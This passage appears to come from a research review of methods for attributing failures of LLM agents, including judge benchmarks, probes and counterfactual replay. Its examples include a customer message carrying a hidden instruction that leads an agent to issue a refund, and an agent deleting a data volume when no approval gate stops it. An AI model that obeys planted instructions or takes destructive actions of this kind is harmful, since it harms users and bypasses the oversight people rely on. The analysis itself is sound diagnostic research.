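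An investigator who groups the causes of an incident into model, scaffold, guardrails and environment has only 16 sets to consider, so the arithmetic is easy. Finding out what would have happened under each set of repairs is much harder. Triantafyllou and colleagues assumed that they knew every player's strategy and every random draw in their card game, but they still had to choose among causal models, because several can fit the same observed behavior and imply different outcomes for an action nobody took.

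## Evidence from reading transcripts

In most investigations of a failed agent, a person or a language model first reads the transcript and names the step or component that went wrong. Researchers call a language model in this role a judge, and sometimes it is the same model that ran the agent, explaining its own actions afterwards. Reading takes little effort and requires only the transcript. But a causal claim also depends on what would have happened if that step or component had been different, which the transcript doesn't show and the reader has to imagine.

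Late errors are also easier to see than early ones. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang et al., 2026) describes a run in which a wrong click at step 12 takes a web agent to an irrelevant page, and the agent's failed attempts to recover are more conspicuous than the click. The paper calls this downstream contamination because later steps inherit the original mistake.

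### Naming the faulty step

The first benchmark for this task, Who&When, appeared in 2025 and contains 184 failed runs of multi-agent systems. Experts marked the agent and the step responsible for each failure, and a judge has to match their answer. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, write out the definition behind the labels. Take a failed run, replace the action at step t with a correct one, keep everything before it, and let the system continue from there. If the run now succeeds, step t is a decisive error. The root cause is the earliest decisive error:

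t* = min { t : the run succeeds once action t is corrected }

This definition applies the but-for test to steps and adds a rule for choosing among the causes it finds, so it has the same problem with backup causes. In the earlier case, two agents send the same delete call, and correcting either call alone does not save the data. Neither call is a decisive error, so under the definition neither is the root cause. An expert reading the log would probably still mark the first call.

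The benchmark came with three ways of prompting a judge. In the all-at-once method, the judge reads the whole transcript and names the step where the error occurred. In the step-by-step method, the judge reads one step at a time and decides at each whether the error has occurred. In binary search, the judge picks the half of the transcript that contains the error, then the half of that half, and so on. The best result in 2025 was naming the right step in roughly 14% of runs.

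Newer models do much better. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, report these scores for naming the exact step. The random guesses come from Jin and colleagues:

| Judge | Short runs (about 9 steps) | Long runs (about 29 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% |
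| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% |
| Random guess | 16% | 6% |

All the judges' scores on long runs are multiples of 1/28, so there seem to be only 28 long runs, and the gap between 39% and 36% is a single run. The agent is easier to identify than the step. Opus 5 named the right agent in 82% of the long runs.

### Injected errors and the traces they leave

Expert labels are expensive, and other experts can dispute them. *Who&When Pro* (2026) uses deliberately caused failures instead. A program replays a successful run exactly up to some step, injects an error there, and lets the run continue. The benchmark contains 12,326 failed runs made this way, drawn from 26 other benchmarks. Since the original run succeeded from the same point, the injected error probably caused the failure. This is a better basis for a label than a reader's opinion, but because the agent's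 behavior is partly random, the resumed run could also have failed for another reason.

On a test portion of the text runs, Jin and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna named the injected step in 33% of cases when given the whole transcript at once and 64% when given it step by step. A random guess was right 26% of the time. Their method, which trains a small network on the internal states of an open model, reached 91%. The same method, trained on different data, reached 45% on the short runs of Who&When and 33% on the long ones.

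An audit of such benchmarks makes the 91% look less impressive. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) tested whether a program could predict the labels without comparing any two steps. In one injected error, an agent in a text game declares that a book is ready to be placed, although an earlier step noted that the book was not there, so a reader should need both steps to see the mistake. Yet a simple classifier that scored the words of each step separately found the injected error in all 311 runs of this agent, ALFAgent, and in 95% of 3,276 runs of another system, smolagents. GPT-4.1, with the whole transcript available, found it in 58.8% of the ALFAgent runs.

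A flaw in the injection process explains part of this. In 310 of the 311 ALFAgent runs, the agent's written reasoning stops at the injected error, so picking the last step with reasoning nearly always gives the right answer. Xu and Gao trained open models as judges on the labels, and these scored at least 99.7%, mostly by learning where the reasoning stopped. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning after the error, the trained judges' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of prompted judges that had never seen the labels fell by at most 9.

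The smolagents result has a different explanation, since reasoning there usually continues to the end. Xu and Gao leave open whether the injected steps contain some trace of the injection or just mistakes obvious enough to recognize from the step alone. Either way, the two systems account for 57% of the benchmark's text runs, so a trained method could get about 55% of all text runs right without tracing an error through a run.

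Failures that agents produce on their own are a fairer test. A second benchmark in the audit, AFTraj, mixes 108 injected failures with 55 natural ones. A classifier that read only the current turn and GPT-4.1 each got 82 of the 163 right, but on different runs:

| | Injected failures | Natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Word classifier | 66% | 20% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48% | 55% |

This is some evidence that prompted judges do more than pick up surface cues. It is weaker than it looks because all the coding failures were injected, and most of the natural failures came from another kind of task.

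Scoring rules can also make a judge look more accurate than it is. In a third benchmark, Aegis, the judge names every faulty agent in a conversation. A program that blames every agent scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, compared with 50.0% for GPT-4.1. When Xu and Gao gave credit only for naming exactly the right set of agents, the program scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

### Probing a judge's internal states

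A judge might contain more information about a failure than appears in its answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this with linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. They ran each transcript through a small open model, recorded its activations at the end of every step, and trained a probe to pick out the labeled step. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, the best prompting method found the labeled step in 14% of short runs and 7% of long ones, while the probe found it in 48% and 29%. They call this difference a "knows-but-won't-say gap".

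That name is too strong. The probe was trained on labeled runs and the prompted model was not, so some of the gap between them may come from the probe learning what annotators tend to mark. The audit of Who&When Pro shows how well a trained classifier can do using only those tendencies. Comparing the probe with a word classifier trained on the same labels would help show how much of the gap they explain.

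A second experiment gives somewhat better support. Zheng and colleagues identified attention heads (components that control which earlier text a model draws on) that tended to focus on the labeled step, then passed the step these heads picked out to the heads that shape the answer. This raised the same Qwen model's score from 14% to 30% on short runs, so the model could at least use the information. But the researchers still needed labels to choose the heads, and even the probe's 48% is slightly below what GPT-5.6 and Opus 5 achieve with an ordinary prompt.

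### When several answers are right

All these scores assume that each failure has one correct label. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) rejects that assumption. Three experts, hired after interviews and trial annotations, independently read 289 failed runs. Each expert decided whether each step contributed to the failure, explained why, and described what the agent should have done instead. The experts disagreed about the faulty step in up to about 60% of cases.

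Much of the disagreement came from different ideas of a correct run. One expert might think the agents should have searched the web first, while another finds it acceptable to start by writing code. The two then blame different steps even though they agree on what happened, which is the problem of normality again. The benchmark keeps all the labels and ranks the steps by how many experts chose them, so developers can begin with the steps everyone marked.

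In and colleagues found that language models, when sampled several times, recover many of the experts' different answers. They conclude that the earlier low scores came mainly from the single-label assumption. Structural theories partly support this conclusion, since a single failure can have several but-for causes. However, a test is easier when it allows several attempts and accepts several answers, so not all of the improvement reflects better diagnosis. Agreement among readers also does not establish that the step they chose made any difference to the outcome.

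### Checking labels against the chance of success

Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, measured whether it did. They took failed runs of a coding agent, rebuilt the exact state of the environment after a given step, and restarted the agent from there many times with fresh randomness. The fraction of restarts that succeed estimates what they call the prefix value:

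V(hₜ) = the probability that the agent succeeds, given the history hₜ up to step t and the steps it has left

Before the first step, V is the agent's ordinary success rate on the task, and at the end of a failed run it is 0. The drop at step t is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), and the decisive step is the one with the largest drop. Dividing each drop by the starting value gives that step's share of the loss, and the shares add up to 1. If V starts at 0.5, falls to 0.1 at step 6 and reaches 0 at step 12, then step 6 has a share of 0.8 and step 12 has a share of 0.2.

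The point of no return is the earliest step after which success stays very unlikely. Shen and colleagues require the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval for V to be at most 0.15 at that step and every later one. Twenty-four restarts without a success are enough to meet this standard at a given step.

In one run, the agent searched for a file at step 6 and turned to the wrong class in the code. Nine of 32 restarts from before the search succeeded, but none of 32 from after it did. A file search does not look like a mistake. Like this one, 81% of the decisive steps only read something, and in 35 of the 47 failed runs the decisive step came no later than the agent's first edit.

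Four judges (GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3) then read the 47 transcripts and named the first mistake in each, or answered that there was none. Their 188 answers fell as follows:

| Where the answer fell | Number |
|---|---|
| Before the decisive drop | 67 |
| At the decisive drop | 7 |
| After it, up to the point of no return | 45 |
| After the point of no return | 43 |
| No mistake found | 26 |

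The chance of success did not drop at 107 of the 162 steps the judge named (66%). With a weaker agent the figure was 63%, and 14 of 240 answers named the decisive step. A human engineer did not clearly do better, as the chance of success did not drop at 5 of the 10 tested steps the engineer had labeled. The two GPT-6 judges also found a mistake in 8 of 10 successful runs that Shen and colleagues had mixed in without telling them.

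The 7 in 188 figure overstates the judges' failure, because the decisive step is hard to measure. In simulations, the full procedure recovered it exactly only 28% of the time, so even a judge with perfect knowledge would often have seemed wrong. In 30 of the 47 runs, no single step accounted for half of the loss, so asking for one step makes little sense for those runs. The 66% figure is more reliable but also noisy. With 16 restarts on each side of a step, a true fall from 0.4 to 0.3 would look like no fall about a third of the time.

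The two methods also differ because the definition behind Who&When replaces an action with a correct one, while V compares it with what this agent usually does at that point. Suppose the agent opens a reasonable but misleading file at step 5, and this always leads it to make a wrong edit at step 9. V falls to 0 at step 5. A reader finds nothing to correct at step 5 and marks step 9, where V can't drop because it is already 0. But a correct edit at step 9 would have saved the run, so the wrong edit is a but-for cause of the failure. A zero drop in V at the labeled step therefore doesn't prove that the label is wrong.

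It does make the label a poor guide to where to restart the agent. Shen and colleagues estimated that restarting where V showed a fresh run was more likely to succeed would raise the success rate on these tasks from 0.44 to 0.57. Restarting at a judge's label lowered the rate by 0.03 to 0.08, partly because the judges would also have restarted runs that were about to succeed. Other researchers edit the suspect step and re-run it, which tests the reader's claim more directly.

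A limitation of prefix values that matters more for dividing responsibility is that every restart used the same scaffold, tools and restrictions. If the scaffold had hidden an error message throughout, it would have lowered the agent's chances from the start without necessarily causing a drop at any step. The shares would still have added up to 1, but they would have assigned all of the loss to steps in the run and none to the scaffold itself.

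### What the labels let a judge name

Most step benchmarks exclude such causes by design. Jin and colleagues state that they consider only the model's actions as candidate causes. A judge applying this rule to the deleted volume could name the delete call or an earlier model action, but not the broad credential or the missing approval gate.

MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, classifies whole runs instead of steps. According to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), it sorts 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks into 14 failure modes. *Superficial Success vs. Internal Breakdown* (2026) describes the three groups of modes as problems of system design, misalignment between agents, and faulty verification of results. The modes include missing termination conditions and insufficient verification, so MAST can record that something was missing or inadequate. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026)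 quotes the conclusion of MAST's creators that better base models will not remove every kind of failure and that good organization matters too.

Many individual modes still describe something an agent did or failed to do. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026), which uses MAST to classify its own agents' failures, lists "fail to ask for clarification", "task derailment" and "incorrect verification" among them. A missing approval gate might count as insufficient verification, though that mode is about checking whether results are correct, while a gate controls whether an action may happen. The broad credential doesn't obviously fit any of the modes.

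*Co-Harness* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the scaffold. Its judge, HarnessCritic, assigns each failure to an ambiguous prompt, a tool schema error (a faulty definition of how to call a tool), a missing skill, a middleware mismatch, a memory overflow, or agent error. Middleware here means the main loop, context management, and the hooks that can intercept an action, so a missing gate would fit under middleware mismatch. HarnessCritic also proposes a repair. The example in its instructions changes an empty setting to one that retries a call after a rate limit, so the cause it identifies is in effect a missing component.

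HarnessCritic reverses the default used in step benchmarks. After inspecting the scaffold, it attributes a failure to the agent only if the model still seems to be at fault, so an ambiguous failure that counts against the model in Who&When could count against the scaffold here. Two human experts who applied the same categories to 200 failures agreed well (a kappa of 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). But they had 90 minutes for all 200, or 27 seconds per run, which is hardly enough to trace a cause through a long transcript.

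In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) assign fault to broader categories, such as the model, the harness, the environment or the grader that scores the task. They tested judges on 50 failures whose records had a median length of 286,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). On a first reading, Claude Opus 4.8 caught 5% of the failures caused by defects in the benchmark, such as a service that broke down or a grader that did not match the instructions. After one prompt to keep looking for evidence it had not examined, it caught 50%, with no false alarms. So a judge may overlook the environment even when it has a category for it. More prompting doesn't always help, however. On the short runs of Who&When, where little remained unread, three further prompts lowered GPT-5.5's score from 0.516 to 0.437.

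Applied to the deletion, the schemes compare roughly as follows:

| Scheme | What a judge can name | Missing gate | Broad credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | One step and its agent | No | No |
| In and colleagues | Any number of steps, with reasons | Only in the written reason | Only in the written reason |
| MAST | Failure modes of the whole run | Loosely, as insufficient verification | No clear place |
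| Chen and colleagues | A scaffold fault or agent error | Yes, as middleware | No clear place |
| Raj and colleagues | Model, harness, environment or grader | Yes, as harness | Yes, as environment |

A step label can't represent an omission well. The gate was missing at every step of the run, and somebody chose the credential before the run began. The gate should have acted at the step with the delete call, but labeling that step wouldn't show whether the investigator blamed the model for issuing the call or the product maker for letting it through. A step label also can't represent a joint cause, such as the failure of both the monitor and the blocker.

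Written explanations are of limited help. In and colleagues let the experts they hired describe the ideal action at each step, but it had to be an action by the agent. An expert who thought a person should have approved the deletion would have to write that the agent should have asked for approval, which would record a missing guardrail as a mistake by the model.

A judge can identify a missing check only if it has information about which checks the system could or should have had, and the transcript may not include this. Chen and colleagues give HarnessCritic the scaffold's configuration along with each failed run, so its input at least shows which hooks exist. They acknowledge that its attributions become less accurate when a failure requires reasoning about how the program would otherwise have run, as blaming a missing check does.

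## Evidence from re-running failed runs

In counterfactual replay, an investigator restarts a recorded run from some step with one thing changed, to see whether the outcome changes. This can test whether a step that a judge identified as faulty made a difference. An early version, *AgenTracer* (2025), replaced agents' actions with corrections from an "oracle" and used the results to train a model to identify faulty steps. Later methods differ in what they change and how they account for chance.

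### Five ways to change a run

*Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) treats a run as a structural causal model. The state before each step is everything the AI model receives as input, including the system prompt, tool descriptions and message history. The AI model draws an action at random, with probabilities that depend on the state. The environment returns a result, which becomes part of the next state. At the end, a function supplied by the investigator scores the outcome from 0 to 1. An intervention changes one of these variables, and the agent then makes all its later decisions afresh. Because those decisions are partly random, the investigator repeats the continuation many times and measures how often it ends badly.

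In Shah's example, a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to refund it, calls the refund tool and writes a polite confirmation. A reader might blame the refund call, but the agent had already made the decision one step earlier. Shah's software offers five interventions, which line up roughly with the parts of an agent:

| Intervention | In the refund case | What it bears on |
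|---|---|---|
| Redraw an action | The model decides again from the same state | The model: how likely it was to decide differently |
| Force an action | The agent declines the refund | The model: whether a different decision would have prevented the harm |
| Replace a tool result | The lookup shows an order that does not qualify | The tools, or the data behind them |
| Edit the history | The hidden instruction disappears, or a missing refund policy appears | The scaffold, if it assembled the input badly; the environment, if outsiders wrote the text |
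| Swap the model | A different model takes over at the decision | The model, compared with a particular alternative |

Editing the history changes only what the agent sees. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, point out that if an error has already changed the world, a repaired history no longer matches it. If an investigator erased the delete call from the history after the volume was gone, the agent would be working from a record that showed the volume intact. To find the full effect of the call, the investigator has to restart the run from before the call.

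An investigator who re-runs a failed run with a different model needs to choose a fair substitute, because a strong enough one would make almost any failure look like the original model's fault. *Repairs for Whom?* (Liao and Liang, 2026) describes a failed run in a simulated household where a more capable model, Qwen3.8-flash, succeeded from every point tried, even when it had to continue from the original agent's actions. Such a result is stronger evidence that the original model was at fault if the investigator can say why that model should have performed as well as the substitute.

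### Redrawing one step redraws the rest

Rerunning a failed run can make an irrelevant step appear to matter as much as the step that caused the failure. Suppose a run has three steps and only the second affects the outcome. Step 2 goes wrong 30% of the time, and it went wrong in this run. If the investigator reruns from step 3, every rerun still fails. If the investigator reruns from step 2, only 30% fail. Rerunning from step 1 also gives a 30% failure rate, because those reruns repeat step 2 as well.

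Shah's solution is the point-of-commitment rule, which selects the latest step where redrawing still has an effect distinguishable from zero. Here the rule selects step 2.

The rule works well when one step decides the outcome, but less well when a run fails gradually. The share of reruns that succeed after redrawing a step is the prefix value just before it. In the earlier example, that chance of success fell from 0.5 to 0.1 at step 6, which Shen and colleagues would call decisive, and to 0 at step 12. With 100 reruns per step, Shah's rule would select step 12, since about ten reruns from there would succeed. With only ten, about one would succeed, which is too few to distinguish from zero, so the rule would usually select step 6. The selected step can therefore depend on the number of reruns.

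For failures that require two mistakes, Shah estimates Shapley values by holding some steps at their original actions and redrawing the others. One test uses a synthetic causal model in which the run fails only if two particular steps both go wrong. Each goes wrong with probability 0.3 when redrawn, so a fresh run fails with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The original actions therefore raise the failure probability by 0.91, from 0.09 to 1. Shah's estimates were 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and about 0 for an irrelevant third, totaling 0.909. Redrawing one step at a time counts part of the effect twice. Redrawing the first step also redraws the second and lowers the failure rate by 0.91, while redrawing only the second lowers it by 0.7, for a total of 1.61.

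This confirms that the estimator works on a tiny causal model with a planted cause, but it is much weaker evidence about agents that take dozens of steps. Shah's demonstrations also use simulated tools and exclude tools with real side effects, such as one that deletes a volume.

### Repairs that turn failure into success

Other methods make a specific repair and check whether the run then succeeds. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this for teams of agents that follow an orchestrator's instructions. It splits each failed run wherever the orchestrator made a new plan and uses a language model to identify a possible mistake in each part. It then edits the orchestrator's plan or message where the mistake was identified and runs the system from there three times.

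The diagnosis counts as validated if at least two of the three reruns succeed. It counts as refuted if the agents carry out the edit in at least two reruns but make little progress. In one refuted case, the language model had attributed the failure to a web-browsing agent not finding a data file. The edit was an instruction to open the file, which the agent had already opened, and the reruns failed as before.

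On two sets of difficult web tasks, 17.6% of the reruns succeeded, compared with 27.5% on easier tasks and 49% on math problems. Of 171 diagnoses on the difficult tasks, Ma and colleagues validated 27 and refuted 31. Another 105 were inconclusive, often because the agents did not carry out the edit.

*CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) tests individual steps of a single agent's run. A language model writes three small corrections for each step. The step gets a responsibility score of 1 if any correction turns the failure into a success, and 0 otherwise. Across four benchmarks, the method repaired 555 of 1,299 failures (42.7%).

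That figure overstates how much Bonagiri and colleagues tested by experiment. On the two web-research benchmarks, they had a language model predict whether the corrected run would succeed instead of re-running it. They checked a sample of these repairs by hand and judged about nine in ten correct. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly has a language model simulate the corrected run.

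The language model that wrote the repairs was also shown the correct answer and told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate fell by 21 percentage points on one web-research benchmark and by 6 on the other, but it barely changed or rose slightly on math and code. A correction containing information the agent never had could make a run succeed even if the agent did nothing wrong at the corrected step.

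*REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of a repair to improve the diagnosis. The method picks a suspect step, replays the run with a repair designed for that diagnosis, and treats a change in the outcome as evidence about which step was at fault. According to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it includes two controls, a placebo and a repair at the wrong step. The placebo helps show whether any interruption would have changed the outcome, and the wrong-step repair helps show whether the location matters. However, the repaired runs used a temperature of 0 and the controls used 0.2. Temperature controls how random a model's choices are, so the two sets of runs differ in randomness as well as in the repair.

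These controls matter because a re-run can succeed by luck. Suppose a step is harmless and re-runs from it succeed 20% of the time without any repair. Three re-runs with useless repairs would then include at least one success 49% of the time, which is enough for a responsibility score of 1 under Bonagiri and colleagues' rule. They would include two or more successes 10% of the time, which is enough for Ma and colleagues to validate the diagnosis.

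### A repair or a lucky second attempt

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much chance affects whether a run fails. They collected 536 failed runs from three multi-agent systems on web tasks and restarted each from the beginning. The same failure came back only 68% of the time, even at temperature 0. With three attempts per task, 6.9% of the failures became successes without any repair. They also re-ran 54 originally successful runs three times each, and 39 failed at least once.

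A rerun can pass without fixing the original problem. One task was to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years, but the pages the agents retrieved did not contain the data. A rerun produced the accepted answer, 30%, but its output acknowledged that the figure was based on general weather patterns.

Luan and colleagues then replayed each run up to a step that showed symptoms of failure and added a repair instruction. This fixed 20.15% of the failures in one attempt. Replaying from a random step without evidence of symptoms fixed 3.73%, and replaying from the last step fixed 1.31%. The difference is too large to be luck, but it does not show whether choosing the right step or writing a useful instruction mattered more, because only the first method had both.

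On other tasks, luck explains much more of the apparent success of repairs. *MASIF* (2026) compares repairing a suspect step with restarting from the same point without a repair. Repairs clearly helped in four of seven configurations. On math problems, however, 42.1% of the failed runs succeeded when restarted without a repair, and repairing the step added no clear benefit. Ma and colleagues' 49% came from the same type of math system and set of problems. The two experiments used different runs, so their figures are not strictly comparable, but many of the successes Ma and colleagues counted may have needed no repair.

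Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, build this comparison into the score. An AI model reads a failed run in a simulated back office, chooses one step and supplies a replacement action. The original agent then continues five times from that action and five times from its own original action at the same step. The score is

success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

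Grok 4.7 scored highest of 13 models on 62 failures, at 51.3 percentage points after subtracting the success rate from replaying the agent's own action. Such replays succeeded 27.7% of the time at randomly chosen steps, so without the subtraction, worthless diagnoses would have been credited with fixing more than a quarter of the failures.

| Study | Tasks | Success without a repair | Success with a repair |
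|---|---|---|---|
| Luan and colleagues | Web tasks | 6.9% within three full reruns | 20.15% in one attempt |
| *MASIF* | Math problems | 42.1% | No clear improvement |
| Canale and Soulis | Simulated back office | 27.7% from random steps | 55.8% for the best model |

A repair that clearly beats its placebo made a difference, but the step it replaced did not necessarily cause the failure. In one of Canale and Soulis's cases, an agent handling late deliveries sent an email without the required content. Replacing the email led to success in five of five continuations, against one of five for the original. Looking up an order nine steps before the email led to success in three of five, against none for the original action at that step. Either change could have prevented the failure, though only the email was visibly wrong. Another AI model proposed changing the amount of one refund, which made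 things worse, producing no successes against three for the original action. Canale and Soulis accept that the most effective place to intervene need not be where the failure began.

Ma and colleagues also found that different repairs could each rescue the same run. *Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) therefore searches for every minimal set of repairs that rescues a run, up to a size fixed in advance. Two repairs that each work alone count as two sets, while two that work only together count as one set, which testing single repairs would miss. On 90 synthetic cases, the method found all the correct sets with an average of 25 replays, compared with 56 for an exhaustive search. In the case of the two malicious instructions, such a search would find that both must be removed, which agrees with Halpern's 2015 definition.

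If a run still fails after a suspected cause is repaired, the suspect may still have caused the original failure, because a backup may have produced the same result in the re-run. Suppose two agents send the same delete call. In the original run, the first call deletes the target and the second returns a "not found" error. If an investigator removes only the first call, the second deletes the target instead. Replay can still identify the first call as a cause if the investigator removes it and also holds the second at its recorded error, which takes two interventions at once.

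### Restoring the original run

All of these comparisons assume that the restored run starts where the original left off. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose that anyone who attributes an agent's behavior to something in its history should test the claim by restoring a working state from the middle of the run, changing only that part of the history, and letting the same agent continue. Their proposed standard also requires a replay certificate, a measured rate of agreement between restored runs and an unedited reference run. None of the earlier replay methods they examined reported one. Shah's method includes a rate of matching actions, but the paper gives no figure for it.

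Their own measurement shows that restoring identical files does not guarantee the same behavior as the original run. They saved snapshots of 24 intermediate states from a benchmark whose tools fail at random. A fixed script chose the actions in place of an AI model, so any difference had to come from the tools or the restoration. The five restored copies of each snapshot had identical hashes (short codes that change if the data change) and behaved identically to one another. But they diverged from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

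The snapshots did not save the random-number generator's position. The generator produces a fixed sequence from a starting number, and the original run was already partway through that sequence. Every copy restarted the sequence, so all five had the same tool failures as each other, but not the same ones as the original run. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved and restored the position, the copies matched the original in all 24 states. Rebuilding the state by replaying the recorded steps from the beginning also worked.

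None of this affected the final grade, because the script retried each tool until it worked. Checking only the outcome would have missed the divergence. Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether such differences change what an AI model does, but a model might well respond to an unexpected error by choosing another plan.

Exact replay may be impossible with a hosted AI model. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that when identical requests with the same seed were sent to one hosted service, none of four pairs of answers matched, while all 34 repeated calls matched on a server the researchers controlled. An investigator without that control has to run many continuations and show that restored runs have about the same mix of outcomes as reference runs. Even then, the paper cautions against inferring from matching observations that a repair is useful.

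The outside world can also change between a run and its replay. Luan and colleagues exactly reconstructed the steps before the failure in every run they replayed, but the same failure returned only 81% of the time. In one case, Wikipedia answered a request during the original run but rejected it during the replay.

Reruns also have to use the same version of the AI model. Liao and Liang chose repairs for a small model by testing them on other models, then measured how well the small model did with those repairs. In the household simulator, choosing repairs with a larger model from the same family lowered the small model's chance of success by 0.25, compared with choosing them from the small model's own reruns. Choosing with a further-trained version of the small model lowered it by 0.55 to 0.60. In a smaller set of failures, reruns on the larger model and the small model gave the same best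 place to intervene only 32% of the time, compared with 62% for two halves of the small model's own reruns. If a developer has updated its AI model since an incident, replaying the run on the new version could point to the wrong step.

### Adding a check that was missing

An investigator can test whether an omission caused a failure by adding what was missing and replaying the run. For the deleted volume, the investigator would restart the run just before the delete call, intercept the call, and return a message saying that a person must approve it. The control is the same restart without the approval requirement. None of Shah's five interventions adds a guardrail directly, but replacing the tool result is close to doing so, as long as the tool itself does not run.

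Replaying the run with an approval gate tests the assumption, built into the equation L = M × S × (1 − A), that the gate would have prevented the loss. In the replay, the agent might wait for approval or look for another way to delete the volume. The investigator still has to assume what the human reviewer would have decided, because re-running the agent cannot show this.

An agent's own omissions are easier to test, because the agent could have taken the missing action. In 17 of the failures Canale and Soulis studied, the agent never opened an attachment with information it needed. The diagnosing models' repairs raised the success rate by an average of 50.2 points in these cases, compared with 27.6 points in similar cases where the agent had looked at the images and still failed. Making the agent open the attachment was often enough to fix the run.

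A missing tool is harder to diagnose by replay, because no instruction can make an agent use a tool it does not have. In one of Ma and colleagues' cases, the repair told the web-browsing agent to jump to the bottom of an article, but the agent had no tool for this, so it scrolled down one screen and failed again. Ma and colleagues classified the result as inconclusive, then studied the failed runs, added a scrolling tool and improved PDF handling. After that, edits to the orchestrator's messages could solve three of the previously inconclusive cases. The replays showed that better instructions were not enough, but people had to work out what was missing.

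The verdict also depends on which safeguard is added to the rerun. An approval gate, a delay on deletions and a rule at the infrastructure supplier might each save the data every time. Reruns could rule out safeguards that don't work, such as a warning the agent ignores or a classifier that misses the call, but they could not show which of the effective ones somebody should have installed. That depends on the same norms that lead us to blame the gardener, and not the Queen, for failing to water the plants.

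Testing one safeguard at a time would also miss joint causes such as the monitor and the blocker. With 20 candidate safeguards, there are 190 pairs to test, and each pair needs enough runs to rule out chance. Every restart keeps the broad credential unless the investigator also changes the environment.

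## Experiments that also vary the environment and the scaffold

A replay method that can change only the agent's steps can attribute a failure only to one of those steps, whatever went wrong. Suppose a payment system loses the message confirming that a customer has paid, and the agent, having never seen it, cancels the order. Replaying the run with a different action saves the sale, so the cancellation passes the but-for test. The lost message would pass too, but the investigator can't test it with this method, which can't make the message arrive.

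Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, measured how much this matters in a simulated payment business. Each episode follows one order. The payment settles or fails at some point, and messages report the result to four systems (a payment processor, a ledger, a business-records system and a bank feed). A program delays, drops, duplicates or reorders the messages, leaves ledger entries half finished, and returns out-of-date readings. The agent reads the four systems and must deal with the order before a shipping deadline. Its loss is how much worse off the merchant ends up than under a reference that is told when the payment resolves.

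The agents are scripted procedures rather than language models, so a replay differs from the original only where Sharma changes something. Sharma compares the messages as delivered with the schedule that would have occurred without faults, and treats each difference as a separate fault that can be repaired. An episode has 7.6 such faults on average. An earlier attempt to analyze whole types of fault, such as "delay", failed. In 199 of 240 episodes, analyzing the types separately and then combining them did not reproduce the actual deliveries, because one type can create the conditions for another. For example, some messages can swap places only after a delay has bunched them together.

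### Splitting the loss three ways

Sharma divides each loss into three terms. "Policy" here means the agent's decision procedure, not its guardrails.

- Infrastructure effect = actual loss − loss with every message repaired
- Policy effect = loss with every message repaired − what the best available policy would lose with every message repaired
- Residual = what the best available policy would lose with every message repaired

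If an agent loses $100 but would have lost only $30 with every message intact, and the best policy would have lost $10, the terms are $70 ($100 − $30), $20 ($30 − $10) and $10. The terms always add up to the loss because the intermediate amounts cancel.

They are not shares, however, because the first two can be negative. One scripted agent ships as soon as the ledger shows any activity. Faults reduced its losses overall because a missing message sometimes stopped it from acting too early, so its infrastructure effect was −6.8% of its total loss. The policy effect is negative when an agent does better than the reference policy, which happened in 6.9% of episodes. The split also depends on the choice of reference policy, since a better one would move some of the loss from the residual to the agent's policy.

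To test methods of attribution, Sharma planted known causes in 545 episodes. In 169, a single fault causes a loss of money, and in 126, two faults cause it together though neither would alone. In 70, the loss is overdetermined, because either of two faults would be enough to cause it. In the remaining 180, the agent's own decisions cause the loss and no fault matters. Every episode also contains faults that Sharma had checked were harmless. Without these, a rule of blaming the earliest faulty message was always right, because there was nothing else to blame.

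| Method | One fault | Two faults, both needed | Two faults, each enough | Agent at fault | Loss removed by repair | Replays per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's steps only | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 70.5 |
| Blame the first late or missing message | 7% | 13% | 53% | 0% | 12.5% | 1.0 |
| Repair one message at a time | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 82.4% | 8.4 |
| Find a minimal sufficient set | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2.3 |
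| Shapley value | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 280.1 |

The agent-only method's zeros follow from its design, so they needed no experiment. The experiment adds the size of the mistake in this simulator, where the method wrongly attributed $114,383.40 of infrastructure losses to the agent. Repairing what the method identified recovered none of the infrastructure loss, but this zero is also partly due to a definition, because Sharma does not count a change to the agent's decision as a repair.

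The method is also not a copy of any published tool. Sharma says Shah's replay method has the same limitation, which is a fair description of how it ranks steps, because the ranking resamples only the agent's actions. But Shah's software also lets an investigator replace a tool result, which could reveal that the agent acted on bad information.

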